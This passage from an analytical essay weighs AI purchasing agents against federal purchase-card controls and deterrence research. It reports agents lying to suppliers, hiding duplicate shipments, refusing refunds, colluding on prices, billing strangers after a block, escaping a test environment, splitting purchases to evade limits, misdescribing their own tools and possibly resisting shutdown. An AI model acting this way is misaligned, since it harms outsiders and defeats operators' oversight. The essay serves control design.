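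It is unclear whether current models are much harder to fool than earlier ones, though they handle bad prices better. In the simulation, some suppliers try to exploit the buyer, and the best models still make money by haggling persistently or going elsewhere. The real-money trials of late 2026 measured profit rather than resistance to con artists, so operators can't assume that a model that spots an inflated soda price will also resist a persistent customer with a convincing story.

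### Pursuing the goal past its authority

In Bottleneck Labs' trial, email providers blocked the agent running on the model Qwen 3.8 because it had sent so many messages. The agent switched to sending invoices through Stripe and billed strangers $12,431 for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices. The agent had only $300, so no limit on its spending would have contained this. A card limit caps what can leave the account, but other people can still make claims against the operator for what the agent did.

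The simulation has produced many smaller cases. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text in front of the model, or if the model's reasoning shows it made up the figure. By that standard, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 all lied to suppliers in September 2026. Opus was paying $1.35 per soda when it told a new supplier it paid $1.00, and the supplier matched the invented price. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had never charged it for. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that its policy was to conceal duplicate shipments.

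Refunds followed the same pattern. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds over six competitive runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of all in September and never lied to suppliers, so models didn't have to be dishonest to do well.

Good conduct in one model also doesn't reliably carry over to the next. Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its competitive games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, but it still lied to suppliers and refused refunds. OpenAI's models had appeared to behave well until GPT-6 Sol.

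Some of this behavior also appears outside simulations. In the December trial, Gemini 4 Neon twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms, while Fable refused to. Umoh recounts that in July 2026, in an incident that did not involve a shop, an experimental OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and got into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face.

Among cardholders, the closest equivalent to an agent deceiving a supplier is the split purchase. An employee who divides a $12,000 order in two to avoid the single-purchase limit usually wants to get the goods sooner for the agency's benefit and sees the limit as an obstacle. An agent that deceives a supplier is also acting for its operator, but an outsider bears the loss. Auditors who look only for money the operator lost would record GPT-6 Sol's free stock as a saving.

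### Repeating an error at machine speed

The agent in the Stockholm café ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and four first-aid kits for a handful of employees, as well as canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can work with at once. Once an old order had dropped out of the window, the agent no longer remembered placing it. A human shopkeeper who forgot an order would still see the surplus stock. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* describes large unnecessary orders at another Andon Labs shop, where the agent had $100,000.

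These orders were wasteful but not especially fast. The best evidence of how fast agents can act comes from messages rather than purchases. Bottleneck Labs' seven agents sent 2,797 spam emails in three days, and one of them, running on Grok 4.5, collected the addresses of about 780 job seekers to write to. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes an earlier 24-hour run in which a single agent took 1,129 actions with its software tools, or one every 77 seconds on average.

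The cardholder at the Department of Agriculture paid $642,000 to a boyfriend over six years. If one in ten of that agent's actions had been a $400 purchase, it would have spent as much in about two weeks. The agent had only $350, so this did not happen, but the calculation shows why a monthly review that is tolerable for an employee may come too late for an agent.

A careless cardholder's habits affect one account, but if a company gives fifty agents the same model and the same faulty instruction, all fifty will tend to make the same mistake.

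### Private gain

The worst purchase card cases involve theft for private gain, and nothing comparable happened in these trials. An agent has no home or partner to spend stolen money on. The closest case was in Project Deal, where a Claude agent bought a bag of 19 ping-pong balls for $3 as a present for itself, because its owner had told it to buy itself something for under $5.

The motive for fraud lies with the people around the agent, such as the requester or the seller. The customer with $50,000 of store credit stood to gain, and so did the Anthropic employees who tried to buy gold bars from the office shop below market value. A dishonest employee could likewise send an agent a false request for tools and take the tools home. Searching an agent's card for signs of a buyer's private spending, such as dating services, would still catch employees who used the agent to buy things for themselves,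 but auditors should look just as hard at who asked for each purchase and who got paid.

### A pilot that would measure the error rate

A company could estimate a usable error rate from its own orders. Suppose it wants to hand routine purchases under $500 to AI agents. It draws 2,000 requests at random from all those that arrive over three months. It randomly assigns half to agents and half to human buyers, and gives both groups the same written rules on price, sellers, permitted goods and proof of delivery. Reviewers compare each request with the receipt and the delivered item, without knowing who did the buying. The review would take about 670 hours at twenty minutes per purchase.

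For every purchase, the reviewers record whether a required step was missing, whether the purchase broke a rule, how much money the company lost, and which of the four kinds of failure was responsible. They should also count requests that the buyer left unfilled, because otherwise an agent as cautious as Astra would get a perfect score by buying nothing. They shouldn't rely on the agent's own account. In 2025 an agent running on GPT-5 gave Andon Labs a convincingly detailed description of a nonexistent tool that it said it used to fill Amazon shopping carts.

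The table gives the precision at the 95 percent confidence level, using GAO's 2017 rates for people as a guide to what reviewers might find.

| Purchases checked in one group | Margin if 22% have a control failure | Margin if 2% are improper | Highest plausible rate of a failure that never appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | ±4.7 points | ±1.6 points | 1% |
| 1,000 | ±2.6 points | ±0.9 points | 0.3% |
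| 3,000 | ±1.5 points | ±0.5 points | 0.1% |

A thousand purchases per group is a reasonable compromise. If the true rates of improper purchases were 2 percent for people and 4 percent for agents, the pilot would have about a three-in-four chance of detecting the difference. It would be too small to show whether agents are slightly better or worse than people.

These margins assume that each purchase is independent, which is a less safe assumption for agents because they share instructions. Say the agents' 1,000 purchases come in 50 batches of 20, with one standing instruction per batch, and errors within a batch have a correlation of 0.1. Statisticians then divide the sample size by 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1, or 2.9, so the 1,000 purchases give only about as much information as 345 independent ones. Spreading the sample over as many different instructions as possible helps more than checking more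 purchases from the same batch.

Ordinary requests will probably include few con artists, so the company needs to test separately whether the agent can be tricked. It could send the agent to 300 test shops with planted instructions or dishonest sellers. If the agent resisted every attempt, the company could rule out a success rate above 1 percent for those particular tricks, though a real attacker would try others. The company should report this result separately, because a rate that combined staged attacks with ordinary purchases would not accurately describe either.

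The results would hold only for the model and instructions the company tested. Given how much behavior changed between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, each new model version needs a new sample, even one of only 300 purchases.

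## Separating controls that block from controls that threaten

A card limit blocks purchases above it no matter who the buyer is, but the threat of dismissal deters only buyers who want to keep their jobs. Many purchase card controls both block and threaten, and audits can't separate the two effects because auditors record whether employees followed a step, not why. If an operator applies the same controls to an AI agent, they will still block purchases but may lose any effect that depended on fear. How much they lose depends on how well threats worked on people.

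### The deterrence calculation

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974) gave economists their standard model of deterrence. In the model, people commit an offense when they expect to get more from it than from any other use of their time. In a simple version, let *g* be the gain from the offense, *p* the probability of punishment, and *f* the dollar value of what the punished person loses. Someone who cares only about the average outcome values the offense at *g* − *pf*, so the threat of punishment deters them when *pf* is larger than *g*.

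Suppose a cardholder could steal $200 worth of tools but would lose $50,000 in pay if the agency punished the theft. If the chance of punishment is 1 percent, the expected loss is $500, which is more than the tools are worth, so the cardholder doesn't steal them. If the chance is 0.2 percent, the expected loss is only $100, and the theft is profitable. The break-even point is 0.4 percent, or one punishment for every 250 thefts.

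An agency that punishes only 0.2 percent of thefts could restore the threat by more than doubling either the odds of punishment or the penalty. A person indifferent to risk would respond equally to either change. Raising the penalty seems cheaper, since detection requires investigators while a fine costs society almost nothing. If offenders are indifferent to risk, Becker's model implies that the cheapest policy is to punish almost nobody, but with enormous penalties. Becker also noted a common view among people with judicial experience that offenders react more to the odds than to the penalty. If they do, the model implies that they like taking risks, and the extreme policy is no longer the cheapest.

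Later research mostly supports the judges. In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin singles out five studies of imprisonment as convincing. One found no apparent effect from harsher federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia. Two found no convincing drop in offending when young people reached the age at which adult courts take over. A fourth found that people in California facing 25 years or more for a third serious offense had arrest rates about 20 percent lower than a comparison group, but the added years in prison probably far outweighed the benefit. The fifth, a randomized trial with people who owed court fines, found a large effect, as the imminent threat of even a short jail term got them to pay.

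Nagin concludes that the certainty of getting caught deters more than the severity of the consequences, but that getting caught must still have some unpleasant consequence. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), from the US Justice Department's research agency, NIJ, gives the same advice, but it draws on an earlier essay by Nagin and so isn't independent support. A literature review from the research firm NSI (2024) ranks the likelihood of consequences first, their speed second and their severity last.

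### Audits in Indonesia and Brazil

Most of that research concerns street crime. The best evidence on officials who spend public money comes from governments that randomly varied the chance of an audit.

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a dirt road with government money. Each village typically received about $8,800 for all its building work. Government auditors normally visited about 4 percent of such projects, but in randomly chosen villages, officials learned before construction began that an audit was certain. Once the roads were complete, engineers dug ten holes in each to measure the sand, rock and gravel, and surveyors asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. Olken used this information to estimate what each road had cost, and counted the difference between that estimate and the village's own accounts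 as missing. Some material always blows away or sinks in, so the team also built four short test roads to measure how much disappears without theft.

J-PAL, a research center that runs randomized trials, reports in its summary *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia* that missing money fell from 27.7 to 19.2 percent of spending. The drop was mostly a response to the threat of audits, because the engineers took their measurements before the main round. Auditors had visited only one village in each subdistrict by then, roughly a quarter of the group.

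Still, the amount of missing money fell by less than a third, even though an audit had become 25 times as likely. Auditors mostly found procedural faults rather than proof of theft, and village officials were rarely prosecuted. The officials mainly risked embarrassment, since the auditors read their findings aloud at a village meeting. Some of the corruption also changed form, as officials who expected an audit gave more of the project's jobs to their relatives.

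A test by Brazil's federal audit agency shows more clearly why a threat works in one place and fails in another. In May 2009 the agency randomly chose 120 municipalities and wrote to their mayors that it would audit 30 of the municipalities a year later. That raised the annual risk of an audit from about 5 to 25 percent. *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction* (Zamboni and Litschig, 2018) found that the share of audited procurement money involved in corruption fell by about 10 percentage points. The quality of local health services, which the auditors judged by asking users, did not improve. Patients still reported absent doctors and clinics that closed during opening hours.

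The same letter went to the same towns, so the difference has to lie in the activities. Officials who rig a purchase leave documents behind and can go to jail, while clinic staff who skip work risk at most their jobs and can dispute what a patient remembers. This fits Becker's model well, since an audit adds little to *pf* if nobody can prove the offense or the penalty is small. The study can't rule out that officials moved their corruption to funds outside the audits or postponed it until the year was over.

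Zamboni and Litschig also found less corruption in open auctions than in purchases where officials could choose the supplier, and the extra audit risk had no effect on corruption in the auctions. An auction limits what a dishonest official can do, so it depends less on the threat of an audit. However, that threat can discourage officials from using auctions. *Distortion by Audit* (Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz, 2023) found that auctions in Chile underwent more than twice as many audit checks as comparable direct contracts, and that auditors detected twice as many infractions in them. Public bodies responded to audits by holding fewer auctions.

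*Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) measured the effect of audits on both corruption and mismanagement, using Brazil's regular audit lottery. Municipalities that had already been audited later showed about 8 percent less corruption than those facing their first audit. Where local media could carry the news, an audit in a neighboring municipality also cut corruption, by 7.5 percent. An estimated 72 percent of the reduction came from the legal penalties that mayors expected. But the audits did not reduce mismanagement even among people, and most of the failures that AI agents have shown so far, such as duplicate orders and misread instructions, would count as mismanagement.

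Simulations by Avis and colleagues also only partly support the rule that a higher chance of being caught deters more than a harsher penalty. A 10 percent increase in legal costs cut corruption by 9.8 percent. A 10 percent increase in the chance of an audit cut it by 14.6 percent among first-term mayors and 9.3 percent among second-term mayors, so the two changes had about the same effect on mayors who could not run again. These results come from a fitted model rather than an experiment, and I would not put much weight on the exact ranking.

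### How much fear kept cardholders honest

Defense Department cardholders faced less risk of discipline than their rules suggested. GAO's *Purchase Cards* (2004) followed up on 120 cardholders whom its earlier reports had cited for improper, abusive or questionable purchases. (GAO calls a purchase abusive if the price was excessive or the government's need for it was doubtful.) The department had disciplined 20 of them and taken no action against 94. The other six cases were still open or involved a written policy that allowed the purchase.

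Even the discipline was mild. Eight people lost their cards, seven had to return the item or repay the cost, three were reprimanded, and two were reprimanded and had to return the item. Those who faced no discipline included buyers of Louis Vuitton folios, a $300 Bose headset, and Oakley sunglasses, for which the recorded justification was "Entitlement". The department sent 33 of the 94 to training, but GAO didn't count that as discipline because every cardholder has to take it.

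Proven fraud could bring severe penalties. After two GAO reports on Navy fraud, the Navy fired six cardholders, confined several service members for 14 to 60 months, and demanded repayment of more than $460,000. Civilian agencies were not always as strict. GAO noted in 2008 that the postmaster who had charged dating services to his card repaid over $1,100 but faced no disciplinary action.

To apply Becker's calculation, suppose that one improper purchase in a hundred is discovered and that the agency then disciplines one buyer in six, as the Defense Department did. The chance of discipline is about 0.17 percent. Even if discipline always meant losing $50,000, the expected loss would be $83, too little to deter a buyer from taking $200 worth of goods. The usual penalty was closer to a reprimand, so the actual expected loss was far lower. GAO chose its examples rather than sampling them, so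 one in six is not a reliable rate for the whole department. It may well be too high for cases that only a supervisor knew about, because a department has more reason to act on a case that GAO has reported to Congress.

GAO's 2017 review put improper purchases at only about 2 percent, although this arithmetic implies that small abuses should have been widespread. Blocking controls explain part of the difference, and discipline may have tightened after 2004. Congress had ordered the Defense Department to write disciplinary guidelines, but the department told GAO that it did not intend to monitor whether commanders applied them consistently. The rest must come from the factors Becker grouped into a catch-all variable, including income from legal work and willingness to break the law.

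Pay may affect whether a threat works. Ferrali and Kim (2021), in *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, followed about 276,000 senior officials in Brazilian municipalities, who resemble cardholders more than elected mayors do. Audits had no visible effect on whether these officials lost or left their jobs, even when the auditors found strong evidence of corruption. The median official earned an estimated 14 percent more than the private sector would have paid, so losing the job would typically have meant a pay cut. But Ferrali and Kim could not tell whether the officials stayed because they valued public service or because they had a steady income from corruption.

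Reputation probably matters more than formal discipline. Nagin suggests that censure from friends and family, and the loss of social and economic standing, may hurt an offender far more than the legal penalty. This harm begins when other people find out, which would help explain why the certainty of being caught matters so much. It would also explain why a public reading influenced Indonesian village officials who had little reason to expect prosecution.

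Many people also behave honestly when there is no penalty for lying. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, asked participants to report ten die rolls and paid them one cent per point reported. About 95 percent of those who reported for themselves told the truth. The stakes were tiny, and the rolls appeared on a computer screen, so participants may have suspected that the researchers could check. Still, conscience and self-image must account for much of the result.

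An operator who replaces cardholders with AI agents therefore loses the threat of dismissal and the restraint that came from employees' concern for their reputations and, for most of them, from conscience. The audits found low rates of improper purchases among employees who had these reasons to follow the rules, so those rates can't be used to predict how often AI agents would make improper purchases under the same rules.

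### Threatening an AI agent

Each part of Becker's calculation becomes doubtful when the buyer is an AI agent. The agent doesn't keep the $200 gain. It has no pay to lose, and the closest thing to punishment is the operator shutting it down. Brazilian mayors heard about audits in the next town, but an agent doesn't normally learn what happened to other agents unless someone adds that information to its instructions.

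Operators can still write a threat into those instructions, and it may well change what the agent does. Language models learn from human writing, in which people usually become more careful after a warning, so a warning can make careful behavior more likely. But this effect comes from the wording, and operators can't assume it will work the way fear does in a person.

Köbis and colleagues show how fragile such effects can be, although they tested prohibitions rather than threats. They gave four language models instructions from people who wanted die rolls misreported for maximum profit. Without a safeguard, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98 percent of the time and Llama 3.3 complied 79 percent. The researchers added one of three messages: a general reminder about honesty, a reminder that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, or a flat prohibition on misreporting. They put each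 message either in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) or at the end of the user's request.

GPT-4, the oldest model, mostly stopped cheating under all six arrangements. The other three cheated more often than not under every arrangement except the flat prohibition at the end of the user's request. No message mentioned a penalty, so the improvement can't have come from fear of one. Moving the same sentence to another part of the prompt also changed the result, whereas a cardholder who fears dismissal will fear it wherever the agency prints the warning. All four models are several generations old, and current ones may respond quite differently.

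To test deterrence itself, an operator could give an agent 1,000 purchasing tasks in which breaking a rule would help it reach its goal, and vary only the instructions. One version would state the rule, another would add that someone checks the purchases, and a third would add that the operator will shut the agent down for a violation. If stating the rule works as well as threatening shutdown, the threat adds nothing. The operator could also vary the stated odds of being caught. In the example with $200 and $50,000, a buyer who weighed the risk would stop breaking the rule once those odds rose above about 0.4 percent.

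An agent that passed this test would create two new problems. First, if it behaves well because its instructions mention monitoring, it may behave worse when it concludes that nobody is watching. Agents can sometimes recognize a test, as one did in Andon Labs' simulation, so tests may make an agent look better behaved than it is. Second, an agent that acts to avoid shutdown has a reason to hide its mistakes or interfere with whoever can shut it down. Shutdown is one of the few responses that certainly works, so an operator shouldn't want the agent to resist it.

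Shutdown does what criminologists call incapacitation, which Nagin distinguishes from deterrence. Incapacitation prevents crimes by removing the offender's opportunity, as prison does, so it doesn't require fear. Of the penalties the Defense Department imposed on those 20 cardholders, only taking away the card would work just as well on software.

### Training and liability as substitutes for fear

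There is a serious case that none of this matters much. Developers train a model by making outputs they reward more likely and outputs they penalize less likely. If the purpose of a threat is to produce a buyer who follows the rules, training can produce one directly. Training takes effect before the first purchase, applies to every copy of the model, and does not require catching anyone. Fear was apparently not what kept most cardholders honest either, so an agent with a trained habit of honesty might do as well as an employee with a conscience.

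Some evidence supports this. The models that Köbis and colleagues tested overwhelmingly reported honestly when people asked them to. They were also less willing to help people cheat on a tax that went to the Red Cross than to misreport a die roll, perhaps because tax evasion is a familiar kind of wrongdoing. GPT-6 Astra also won honestly in Andon Labs' vending simulation.

An operator can't tell which kinds of misconduct the training will prevent. In the same simulation, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected price-fixing but still lied to suppliers. Even a very low violation rate is a problem at high volume. At one violation per 10,000 purchases, an employee making 30 purchases a month would break a rule about once in 28 years, while an agent making a thousand purchases an hour would break one every ten hours. Training is a good reason to choose one model over another and to expect fewer failures, but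 it doesn't cap the loss as a card limit does.

Liability acts on the operator or developer who has to pay for an agent's bad purchases. They have money and a reputation to lose, so Becker's calculation applies to them in full. A company that could save $20,000 a year by dropping delivery checks will keep them if dropping them would cost more than that in expected claims. Liability is therefore a good way to get operators and developers to install controls, but the controls still have to work on the agent. The threat to the company also has the same weakness as the threat to cardholders. If nobody notices the losses, or the injured party rarely claims, the expected cost may be too low to matter.

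### People who let an agent cheat for them

Delegating to an agent also changes how the people behind it behave. Köbis and colleagues had some of their participants hand the die-roll reports to a machine, and varied how they gave it instructions. (The machines in these first two studies were simple programs, not language models.)

| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
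| Wrote a rule for each number on the die | About 75% |
| Chose example data for the machine to learn from | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A participant who writes the rule "if the die shows 1, report 6" has to spell out a lie, while one who turns a dial toward profit can get the same money without doing so. Köbis and colleagues attribute the drop to cheating being morally easier when participants don't have to spell it out. The 15 percent figure is somewhat harsh, because it counts every setting short of full accuracy as a request for at least some cheating, and a few participants may have chosen a middle setting without intending that. But the pattern was nearly identical in the second study, where people could choose whether to delegate, and it held when the dial's labels changed.

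When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for cheating, and in the die-roll task they asked people and machines about equally often. Human agents carried out only 25 to 40 percent of the requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money, while the language models carried out about 60 percent in the tax task and 95 percent in the die-roll task.

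This matters for purchase cards because the cardholder is a check on the requester. A manager who wants a split purchase has to ask another employee to make it, and that employee may refuse or report the request. Some cardholders go along. GAO's 2008 review describes one at the Department of Homeland Security who, instead of seeking competing quotes for three computers, asked the requester to supply two higher quotes. But a manager can't know in advance which cardholders will resist. An agent that does as it is told removes this obstacle, and a manager who types "get this through by Friday, whatever it takes" may not feel responsible for the split purchase that follows.

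Operators can respond by making requesters specify the item, quantity, maximum price and delivery date instead of a goal. The die-roll results suggest that specific instructions keep more people honest, although a quarter of the participants still cheated when they had to write out every rule. Specific instructions also leave better evidence. Requesters should still face the threat of discipline because, unlike the agent, they can lose their jobs.

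### Three questions to ask of any control

An operator can sort controls by asking three questions about each:

- Does it act before money moves?
- Does it work on a buyer who is indifferent to punishment?
- Does it hold at a thousand purchases an hour?

The table applies them to five controls.

| Control | Before money moves? | Works without fear? | Holds at 1,000 an hour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank declines charges above the card's limits | Yes | Yes | Yes, if a limit also covers total spending |
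| A person approves each purchase | Yes | Yes | Only with about 17 people, at one minute per purchase |
| An official reviews the monthly statement | No | In part: it finds bad charges but won't discourage them | No, a month could bring 720,000 purchases |
| A reviewer checks 300 random purchases a day | No | In part, for the same reason | Yes, for errors in at least 1 percent of purchases |
| The agency threatens dismissal | Only if the buyer believes it | No | No, since a disciplinary case takes far longer than an hour |

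A control with one weakness can still be useful. Random checks never stop the first bad payment, but they can reveal a faulty instruction on the day it starts to cause trouble, so the operator can shut the agent down. Human approval is practical for the few purchases above a set dollar amount, even if it is impractical for all of them. The danger is greater when every control has the same weakness. For example, an operator who relies on monthly statements, random checks and a stern warning cannot block a bad payment before the money is spent.

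The third question is easy to underestimate because purchase card limits are set for the pace at which people buy. With only a $400 limit on each purchase, an agent making 1,000 purchases an hour can spend $400,000 in that hour. A $5,000 daily limit would stop the same agent after twelve purchases, or about 43 seconds.

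## Setting spending limits

The bank enforces two limits on a purchase card. The single-purchase limit caps any one charge, and therefore the cost of any one mistake. The billing-cycle limit caps the month's total, which is roughly what a cardholder can spend before an approving official sees the statement. It also helps keep an office from spending money it doesn't have. The Army's *Internal Management Controls* ties both limits to the funds allocated to the account. The limits should also match the cardholder's past spending, to keep the government's exposure low.

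Buyers can spend more than the micro-purchase threshold on a purchase, but they normally have to seek competing quotes first, which protects the government from overpaying or favoring a seller. A bank can't see whether anyone sought quotes, so an agency can enforce the threshold automatically only by setting single-purchase limits at or below it.

A limit that exists only in a written policy doesn't stop a payment. In its 2008 review, GAO described a cardholder at the Department of Energy who paid $112,300 for relocation services with convenience checks, although the department's policy generally prohibited checks above $3,000.

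### How the threshold rose to $15,000

The official *Table of effective dates for MPT and SAT* records when each micro-purchase threshold entered the federal procurement regulation.

| Effective date | Threshold | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| December 1994 | $2,500 | New threshold |
| September 2006 | $3,000 | Inflation |
| October 2015 | $3,500 | Inflation |
| August 2020 | $10,000 | Change in the law |
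| October 2025 | $15,000 | Inflation |

The final rule in the Federal Register (2025) confirms the latest increase. The statute still lists $10,000, which regulators adjust for inflation every five years. Lower thresholds apply to some construction ($2,000) and some services ($2,500). In emergencies such as a major disaster, the threshold is $25,000 for purchases inside the United States and $40,000 for purchases abroad.

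Consumer prices a little more than doubled between 1994 and 2025, so inflation alone would have raised the original $2,500 threshold to about $5,400. Buyers can now spend nearly three times as much in real terms without seeking quotes as they could in 1994.

The threshold may rise much further. A proposal that GSA published in 2026 would raise it to $25,000 at first, to $50,000 in October 2027 and to $100,000 after September 2030. Congress did not enact a similar proposal in 2025. Textiles and Trade's *Chairman's Mark of NDAA FY 2027* (2026) describes a draft of the annual defense bill that would set the threshold at $25,000 and adjust it every three years. The House passed its version of the bill by 216 votes to 212 in July 2026, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*, no version had become law by August.

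Supporters of a higher threshold argue that quotes and paperwork cost too much on small orders. GSA expects the $100,000 threshold to simplify more than 500,000 transactions a year that contracting officers now handle, which would free them for larger contracts. The Professional Services Council (2025), a trade association for government contractors, joined 50 other organizations in a letter to Congress arguing that a $25,000 threshold would save at least $30 million a year and make it easier for small firms to sell to the government. Many of the signatories represent businesses that would benefit.

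The main objection is that buyers who skip competition may pay more, and a small price increase would cancel the savings. At GSA's older estimate of $70 saved per transaction, simplifying 500,000 transactions saves $35 million. GSA puts the affected purchases of products and construction materials between $15,000 and $100,000 at roughly $18 billion a year, so a price increase of 0.2 percent would offset that amount. A contracting officer's work on a $50,000 order surely costs more than $70, but even if each transaction saved $1,000, a price increase of 2.8 percent would offset the savings.

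Agencies also fail to examine small purchases together. *Purchase Cards Cut Red Tape but Not Spending*, from the watchdog group POGO, describes a regional Veterans Affairs office that studied its card data and saved $1.1 million by buying wheelchair ramps under a standing agreement with a supplier. A lower threshold would not have produced this saving, because a buyer can get three quotes for every ramp without ever asking for a bulk discount.

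The argument for a high threshold is much weaker for an operator of AI agents, because software can collect three prices in minutes at little cost. An operator could reasonably require quotes for purchases above $100. Because the agent might invent quotes, as Claude Opus 5.5 invented a price when it bargained with a supplier, the operator should have separate software save the sellers' pages.

### Why a limit per purchase invites splitting

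A cardholder who can't make one large purchase may be able to make several small ones. Bureaucracy Times reports that the 2026 audit of the Department of Transportation found that a Federal Aviation Administration cardholder had worked with a vendor to bill $24,591 over several months, which kept each charge under the card's single-purchase limit. A billing-cycle limit also does little to prevent this, because the total resets every month. In 2001, DOT OIG had already found that the department had weak controls for identifying purchases that cardholders split to avoid card limits.

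GAO's 2008 review includes a similar case at the Department of Agriculture. A cardholder used money left at the end of the year to buy a Toyota Sienna and a Toyota Land Cruiser for nearly $80,000. The Land Cruiser cost more than the maximum for a convenience check, so the cardholder paid for it with three checks.

Federal law forbids dividing a purchase above a certain threshold, now $350,000, into smaller ones to use simpler procedures. The procurement regulation applies the same principle to micro-purchases, which have a much lower limit. A buyer therefore splits a purchase when they divide a single need whose total cost is above a limit into smaller purchases to get under that limit.

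The third element is hard to prove from bank data. Suppose a workshop buys a $9,000 compressor in May and another in July. It has split the purchase if it knew in May that it needed two and bought them separately to stay under $15,000, but not if it bought the second because the first had failed. The charges look identical either way, so software can flag such pairs, but somebody has to find out what the workshop knew in May.

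Buyers also split purchases without meaning to steal or waste anything. Two overseas offices had asked for the Agriculture Department's vehicles, and records showed that the vehicles were shipped to them, though GAO did not check whether the offices needed them. A cardholder may also accept a vendor's offer to send several invoices. The government still loses the competing quotes and the second opinion that the limit was supposed to trigger. The Transportation auditors warned that splits make purchasing less transparent and raise the risk of improper or mistaken spending.

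Raising the threshold makes some split purchases unnecessary. The aviation agency's $24,591 purchase, for example, would fit under a $25,000 threshold. Auditors would then count fewer violations even if nobody bought more carefully.

### How an AI agent might split a purchase

An AI agent can split a purchase just to finish its task. Suppose an operator tells an agent to buy 40 headsets at $30 each by Friday, and gives it a card with a $500 limit per purchase. The order costs $1,200, so the card is declined. The agent then places two orders for $390 and one for $420, and all three go through.

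A declined payment resembles many technical errors, such as the rejection of an email attachment that is too large. The usual advice for those errors is to split the item into smaller parts, and language models have learned from a lot of that advice. The agent cannot tell from the word "declined" that the limit exists so that a person can review large orders.

The public trials with real money did not measure how often agents split purchases. The nearest evidence comes from Bottleneck Labs' trial, where an agent began sending invoices through Stripe after email providers blocked its messages. Operators should therefore expect some agents to work around spending limits too.

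Clearer instructions should help. The operator can explain that the limit applies to everything bought for one task, and tell the agent to ask for more money if the task costs more. Stripe suggests that agents request a budget increase before they reach a limit. The operator could then test the agent on 300 tasks that cost more than the limit, and count how often it splits the order, asks for help or gives up. But the limit should still hold when the agent ignores the instructions, so the operator also needs to cap the total spent on each task.

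### How much a fleet can spend before anyone looks

Imagine that a company runs 40 agents with a cap of $500 per purchase. Each agent can make one purchase a minute, and a person reviews the spending after 24 hours. There are 1,440 minutes in a day, so the most the fleet can spend before the review is:

40 agents × $500 × 1,440 purchases = $28.8 million

Adding caps on the total changes the result dramatically.

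| Limits in force | Most the fleet can spend in 24 hours | Time until spending stops |
|---|---|---|
| $500 per purchase | $28.8 million | It doesn't stop before the review |
| Also $2,000 a day per agent | $80,000 | About 4 minutes |
| Also $10,000 a day for the whole fleet | $10,000 | Under a minute |

The times are for the worst case, in which every agent buys as fast as it can at the maximum price and all the money is lost. In a real fault, spending would probably be slower, and the company might get useful goods for some of the money.

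Shea's totals for fiscal year 2023 imply an average of between two and three purchases a month for each government account. At that rate, 40 cardholders with a cap of $500 per purchase would spend at most about $48,000 a month. The same cap would allow 40 agents to spend 600 times that amount in a single day.

The totals in the table hold only if the operator gets three technical details right. The first is when the cap resets. If a daily cap resets at midnight, agents that go wrong at 11:50 p.m. can use up two days' allowance before a review 24 hours later, so the fleet could spend $20,000 instead of $10,000. A rolling cap, which counts everything spent in the previous 24 hours, prevents this.

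Simultaneous requests can also push spending over a cap. If each of the 40 agents tries to spend $500 in the same second, and the server checks every request against the total spent before that second, it will approve $20,000 against a $10,000 cap. The server has to reserve the money for one request before it considers the next.

Finally, settled charges can exceed the amounts the server approved. If every charge grew by 23 percent, as in Stripe's example, agents could spend about $12,300 under a $10,000 cap. The operator can set the cap lower to leave a margin, or restrict the agents to sellers that charge exactly the approved amount.

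Under a shared cap, a few faulty agents can use up the money and stop all the others. If each agent has a $2,000 cap, five agents can exhaust a $10,000 fleet cap. If the individual cap is $500, it takes 20. Individual caps therefore keep one agent's fault from stopping the others, while the fleet cap limits the damage when many agents have the same fault.

### Adding up charges by seller, task and operator

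To cap total spending, an operator has to decide which charges to add together. The operator can group them in at least three ways, and each shows something the others don't.

| Total kept for each | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Seller | Several bills from one vendor, as at the Federal Aviation Administration | One order divided among several sellers |
| Task | One order divided among several sellers or agents | Charges that the agent records under different tasks |
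| Operator | Runaway spending by any number of agents | A small split within a normal day's total |

Limits on total spending per seller need to cover several months. The Federal Aviation Administration's vendor spread its bills over months, so a weekly total might have missed them. But a company's regular office supplier will also reach a high total in that time by selling it things it needs, so a purchase that exceeds the limit should usually prompt a question from a reviewer, not an automatic refusal.

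Tracking total spending by task is the most direct defense against split purchases, and the order number in a Stripe card's notes makes this possible. In the headset example, the agent had already spent $390 on the order, so a second $390 charge would bring the total to $780 and the operator's server would decline it. The check works regardless of why the agent divided the order, which avoids the hardest part of the federal definition.

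The agent must not be able to create new order numbers, because it could then split the task as well as the purchase. A task also should not get a new allowance when one agent hands part of it to another.

The operator's total spending limit has to cover every way its agents can pay. If some use Stripe cards, others use Mercury cards and a few pay by mandate, each provider sees only part of the spending. A simple solution is to fund all these payment methods from one account that holds only the day's allowance and can't be overdrawn. If all the agents use Stripe, the operator can instead issue their cards under a single cardholder and limit that cardholder's total spending.

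### When the government set limits at $1

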